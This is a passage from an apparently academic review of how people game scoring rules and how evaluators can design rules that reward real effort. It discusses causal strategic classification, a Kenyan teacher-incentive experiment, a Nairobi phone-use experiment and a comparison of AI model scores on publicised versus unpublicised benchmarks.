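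As a grading rule, though, it is what the teacher needs, because it rewards a unit of studying with 1 and a unit of cramming with 0, their true values in knowledge. With the same quadratic costs, a rule $\omega$ raises the outcome by $\lambda\cdot\omega$ and costs people $\tfrac12\,\omega^{\mathsf T}\Omega\,\omega$ in effort. If a unit of outcome is worth as much as a unit of effort cost, the difference between them is greatest when $\Omega\omega=\lambda$, so the best rule is $\omega=\Omega^{-1}\lambda$, which is what the method estimates. Feltham and Xie's regression of value on the measures would give the same weights. The evaluator can find them without knowing what activities exist, as long as she observes how both the scores and the outcome respond to changes in the rule.

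In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) use a sequence of rules to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. They need one round for each variable when costs are similar to those in Shavit and colleagues' paper. Like Miller and colleagues, they find that rewarding an effect of the outcome, such as a recommendation letter that reflects research ability, can improve the outcome itself. The method assumes that the evaluator knows which variables have a direct link, that no hidden variable affects two others, and that applicants already know the whole graph.

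### Keeping predictions accurate

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) focus on an evaluator who only wants accurate decisions. If she uses features that correlate with the outcome but don't cause it, people can change those features without changing the outcome, so the relationship between them changes. She can predict the new relationship from her original data if she knows how people respond. If she uses only causal features, and these are unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome, the relationship stays the same. But people may move to combinations of features that were rare in her data, so she needs new observations to learn what happens there.

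Their algorithm uses both kinds of feature and retrains on new data over ten rounds. They tested it on card-fraud and spam datasets with simulated responses and outcomes. On the fraud data it was 86.6% accurate, compared with 78.4% for a method that accounted for gaming but not for real changes in outcomes, and 66.7% for ordinary training. On the spam data the figures were 92.4%, 84.0% and 75.4%. A version designed to encourage people to move into unfamiliar regions did slightly better on both datasets.

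The new algorithm was more accurate, but it left people worse off on average. On the fraud data, average welfare, which is the benefit of a favourable decision minus the cost of getting it, was 0.25 under ordinary training, −0.48 under the new algorithm, and −0.65 when the algorithm encouraged exploration. Góis and colleagues argue that people may still be better off in the long run if gaming harms them later, as it might harm someone who games a loan application and then cannot repay. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm also needs each feature to be labelled as causal or non-causal. On the fraud data, its advantage over the method that ignored real changes disappeared when all of these labels were wrong.

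Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, try to account for improvement before the evaluator deploys any rule. They assume that people who change their features become as likely to be qualified as people who already had those features. If this holds and higher feature values never make anyone less likely to be qualified, the evaluator can predict the effect of a new rule from past data alone. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features.

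With this assumption, Shrivastava and colleagues take for granted an answer that the other methods use experiments to find. In the software company's records, 80% of contributors were skilled, so they would predict that 80% of new contributors would be skilled too. That prediction is right if contributing builds skill, but wrong if skilled people simply like to contribute. On American home-loan data, their method misclassified 22% of people, compared with 32.5% for a method based on the assumption that people would only game the rule. But they used their own assumption to generate people's new outcomes, so the experiment does not test it.

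Shrivastava and colleagues also recommend that evaluators design for gaming when they cannot estimate how qualification depends on features. Suppose half of applicants with a score of 50 are qualified, and applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points to pass. If the cut-off is 50, people in the 40s move up to 50, where only half are qualified. If it is 60, people in the 50s move up to 60, where more are qualified, and people below 50 stay where they are and fail. The cut-off of 60, which is designed for gaming, is at least as accurate for every applicant, but it makes applicants in the 50s work harder to pass.

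### What the experiments cost

All the methods that learn from people's responses need to observe outcomes. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a university sees college grades only for the students it admits. Podimata describes a method for evaluators who see outcomes only for the people they accept, but in that setting outcomes depend on people's original features, so the evaluator cannot learn whether changing those features helps. Outcomes can also take years to observe. Shavit and colleagues consider their methods best suited to outcomes that are seen quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, and less suited to long-term professional success.

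The trial rules affect people while the evaluator is still learning. Some students in the example would be graded only on the first test and spend two thirds of their effort on cramming. Some of the insurer's customers would get a discount for a motorcycle licence and become more dangerous drivers. Testing the rules on separate groups saves time but treats similar people differently, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair. Shavit and colleagues assume that new people arrive in each round. If the same students returned, what they had learned under one rule would affect the results of the next.

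The evaluator must also be right about how people respond. Shavit and colleagues can add up the results of separate trials because they assume quadratic effort costs, which make people respond gradually to each weight. This fails in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example with gains of 3, where students have a fixed amount of effort. They cheat if only the test counts and copy if only the homework counts. Neither trial raises knowledge, so adding the results would lead the evaluator to conclude that no combination of the two scores will raise it, but equal weights would get students to study the whole time.

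## Do people shift their effort as the models predict?

Nearly all the models predict that when the rule changes, people shift their effort towards whatever activities raise their score. The shift is sudden in some models and gradual in others. Researchers can test the prediction by changing the rule for some people at random and observing what they do.

### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, analysed an experiment of this kind. In 1998 the Dutch charity International Child Support picked 50 primary schools at random from 100 struggling ones in western Kenya and offered their teachers prizes, such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. The prizes went to teachers at the schools with the highest average marks, or the largest improvement, on the district exams. The scheme ran for two years.

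The charity did not want schools to gain by letting weak pupils drop out. Under its formula, a pupil who missed the exams got 15 out of 100 in most subjects, probably less than they would have scored by guessing, and 0 for the English essay.

The table compares the prize schools with the other 50 in the second year. The last column gives 95% intervals based on the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Difference in prize schools | Interval |
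|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Pupils who sat the district exams | +7.0 points | 1.3 to 12.7 |
| Marks on the district exams | +0.14 standard deviations | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Marks on separate exams with no prizes | −0.02 standard deviations | −0.14 to 0.11 |
| Pupils who dropped out | −0.8 points | −3.0 to 1.4 |
| Teachers present on surprise visits | +0.2 points | −5.1 to 5.5 |
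| Pupils with homework the day before | −0.8 points | −9.6 to 8.0 |
| Exam preparation sessions on offer | +7.4 points | 0.7 to 14.1 |

Glewwe and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the rise in the formula score to the extra pupils who sat the exams. Getting more pupils to sit them was attractive because a pupil who got the average mark of 38 added about 25 points more per subject than one who stayed away. A school would have had to raise a pupil's marks by two standard deviations to add as much by teaching. Sitting the exams cost a family about 2 dollars. The penalty for missing pupils did not reduce dropout, which was presumably harder for teachers to change than exam attendance.

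The evidence that pupils learned little of lasting value is weaker. Marks rose only on the exams that counted toward the prizes, but the difference between the two results is not statistically significant. A year after the prizes ended, the gain on the district exams had shrunk to about 0.08 standard deviations, an estimate too imprecise to show whether pupils kept all of the gain or none of it. A summary of Glewwe and colleagues' 2003 working paper stated without qualification that pupils did not retain their gains.

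If the gains did fade, that would fit Harris and colleagues' model of repeated exams, in which studying is worthwhile only when later exams will reward it. The charity announced the scheme for one year, then extended it by another, so teachers had little reason to work toward later results. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent scheme might have encouraged more lasting learning, though Kenyan teachers often move between schools.

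The experiment does not support the multitask model's prediction that rewarded work will displace other work. Attendance, homework and marks on the other exams did not measurably fall. This is less surprising given that teachers missed about a fifth of school days before the scheme began and could add preparation sessions in the evenings and holidays without teaching less. A model that assumes a fixed budget of effort does not account for this slack. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate fall.

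### What kind of test preparation was it?

Koretz's seven kinds of test preparation help sort these responses. Observers in Kenyan classrooms saw no clear change in teaching methods, and attendance stayed the same. But the preparation sessions added teaching time, so they partly fit his category of "teaching more," which advocates of high-stakes tests want.

Teachers also coached pupils, telling them never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. On the harder questions of a separate English exam, pupils in prize schools were 3.6 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was multiple-choice, and 2.2 points more likely when they had to fill in a blank. Only the multiple-choice gain, which is based on four questions, was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. On the district exams, marks rose most in the paper on geography, history and Christian religion,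 where memorising helps most.

Cheating was rare. Teachers at one prize school colluded with the exam monitors, and the charity disqualified the school for that year. A search for suspicious answer patterns found little other evidence of cheating.

The response that mattered most for the prizes was getting more pupils to take the exam. It doesn't fit Koretz's list because it changes who takes the test rather than how anyone prepares for it. Glewwe and colleagues cite similar cases from the United States. Some Chicago schools raised their scores by moving pupils into special education, and school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on test days. A designer who considers only how people might prepare for a test will miss responses like these.

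Three quarters of the teachers surveyed said the scheme had led them to set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference between the two groups of schools. Researchers studying hidden effort therefore need to observe it, or at least ask someone who does not benefit from the answer.

Other school studies also found that marks rose most on the rewarded test. Koretz estimated that a Kentucky scheme raised marks by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test it rewarded and by much less on another test. But in Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman's randomised trial in India, marks also rose on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and in subjects for which teachers were not rewarded. As in Kenya, teachers there held more preparation sessions but did not attend more often.

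Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether the two trials' results differed because of the country, the tests or the scheme. They suggest that strong rewards for individual teachers may encourage real teaching, while weak rewards for a whole school may encourage tricks that take little effort. This is the opposite of the multitask argument for weak incentives. But a larger bonus is also best in the multitask model if rewarded and unrewarded teaching reinforce each other, and the Indian results would fit that case.

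### Do AI developers do better on the benchmarks they publicise?

The comparison between exams that count and exams that don't also works for AI benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale, and predicts a model's score from the difference between them. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

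To look for gaming, they estimated each model's capability twice, first from nine benchmarks that developers publicise and then from ten that developers don't. All the benchmarks date from 2024 or later, which kept the two groups similar in difficulty. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the average rate, though the paper calls it a sixth.

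Ho and colleagues then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap is not statistically significant.

This is a weak test. If random splits produce gaps with a roughly normal spread, a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16 units. The data would then be compatible with a true gap of 0.3 or even 0.4 units, more than half a year's progress. The two groups of benchmarks are also a crude guide to what developers train for, because a benchmark counts as publicised if any of eight developers ever reported a score on it.

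Even a precise estimate of zero would be hard to interpret. It could mean that developers do not train for benchmarks, or that training for one benchmark improves performance on the others, just as learning the rewarded subjects may have helped students in India with the unrewarded ones. The result is therefore mild evidence against very large distortions and little evidence about smaller ones.

In the same paper, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the single scale predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills. It does not show that benchmark scores caused the difference, since the companies may have different customers.

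### Paying people to use their phones differently

Schools offer only a few formulas to compare, and much of what teachers do goes unrecorded. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) avoided both problems in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, gave them a new payment rule each week, and used a smartphone app to record more than a thousand measures of their phone use. They modelled the app on those of Kenyan lenders, which use phone records to decide how much to lend.

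In some weeks people received a flat payment. In others the app paid them for a single behaviour, at a rate such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues chose the behaviour and the rate at random.

People did more of what the app paid for, and some behaviours were much easier to change than others. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a reward of one cent per text message leads a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while the same reward per call leads to only two more calls. Incoming calls, which depend on other people, were even harder to increase, and the average length of calls hardly changed. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to shift these behaviours found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

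Responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, although penalties had less effect. Quadratic effort costs predict this proportional pattern, which supports the assumption behind Shavit and colleagues' method of testing one feature at a time. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by contrast, the agent ignores an activity until it becomes the best one and then does nothing else. The averages do not completely rule out such behaviour, because if people each switched at a different reward, their average response would also be gradual.

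Björkegren and colleagues also checked whether rewarding one behaviour changed others. About 5% of these cross-effects were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. As in the Kenyan schools, there was no clear sign that rewarded effort displaced anything else, but most of the estimates were imprecise.

Paying for one behavior could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts. Björkegren and colleagues suggest they may have been asking friends to ring them.

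### When people have to guess the rule

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. It classified them using a weighted sum of a few behaviours. Half of the design hid this formula, and the other half showed people the weights and a calculator that worked out their payment.

One version of the income formula rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. People who could not see it made about 5 fewer calls a week than in unrewarded weeks and sent about 12 more texts, so on average both changes went against the incentives. People who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant by itself, but across all the formulas, only 38% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the formula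 was hidden, compared with 75% when people could see it.

Effort therefore moved towards what the formula rewarded only when people knew what that was. Models of uncertainty often assume that people have vague but roughly correct beliefs, and predict that they will respond cautiously. But many of these people seem to have had a definite but mistaken idea of how a rich person uses a phone. A hidden rule may be worse than no incentive for an evaluator who wants to encourage particular behaviour.

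An evaluator who wants only accuracy may draw a different lesson, since wrong guesses did little harm to the predictions. But each challenge lasted less than a week, and Björkegren and colleagues never gave a hidden formula for a trait to anyone who had already seen a formula for it. Borrowers who apply repeatedly and share what they find have much more chance to learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

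People who can see the rule do not always choose the best response to it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. In its user study, most participants responded suboptimally even when shown an explanation of the features' importance.

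Mistakes like these matter most when few weightings produce the desired effort. In the classroom where cheating and copying add 4 to a score, only equal weights get students to study. A student who thinks the test counts for 60% would expect 2.4 points from a unit of cheating and 2 from a unit of studying, so would cheat. If cheating and copying added 3, the same student would expect only 1.8 points from cheating and would study.

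The formulas in the Nairobi experiment were unusually easy to follow. People in focus groups struggled with decimals, so the app rounded the weights and quoted prices such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix). Each formula used at most three behaviours. People who face a credit score with dozens of inputs will probably respond less accurately.

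### Does changing the weights help?

The experiment's main purpose was to compare two ways of choosing the weights. The ordinary method picks the weights that best predict income or some other trait from people's normal phone use. The alternative first uses the single-behaviour weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change, then picks the weights that should predict best after people have responded to them.

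The ordinary formula for income deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The alternative deducted only 0.11 cents, because texts are easy to change. It put more weight on evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change, and kept most of the reward for calls.

The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all traits. The last row shows what Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted for the published formulas.

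| | Ordinary weights | Weights that anticipate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Published formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Published formula, as predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

When people could see the formula, the adjusted weights reduced the error by a statistically significant 11%. For income alone, the reduction was 5% and could easily be due to chance. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had put such rules into use and tested them on people trying to beat them.

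The model correctly predicted which formula would do better, but publishing the ordinary formula did less than a quarter of the predicted damage. An evaluator could reasonably use such a model to choose between rules, but not to estimate how much people will game a vulnerable rule.

The method needs estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, and people are poor at guessing these. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff of the centre that ran the study, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values. The predictions implied that calls were about 1.4 times as hard to increase as texts, but the measured ratio was about 14. In simulations, weights based on these guesses still achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

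These results all concern accuracy. Making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so every response in the experiment was gaming, and the new weights could at best limit the loss of accuracy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight acknowledge in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, that their model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome. The experiment therefore does not show that an evaluator can get people to do more valuable work by changing the weights.

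The Kenyan school experiment does not show this either, because it compared one prize formula with no prizes. Neither study tests Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for when a rule can produce a chosen effort profile. To test it, researchers would need activities that they can observe but the evaluator cannot, including at least one that raises several scores, as studying does. They would also need to know how much each activity adds to each score, and to vary the weights at random.

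In the classroom example, the model predicts that when cheating is only moderately easy, changing the test's weight will switch students between studying and cheating. When cheating is easy enough, it predicts that no weighting will get them to study. The second prediction is stricter, and some students would probably study anyway because they like the subject or dislike cheating. Researchers would therefore have to measure how much students study when no grade depends on it, then check whether any choice of weights leads them to study more.
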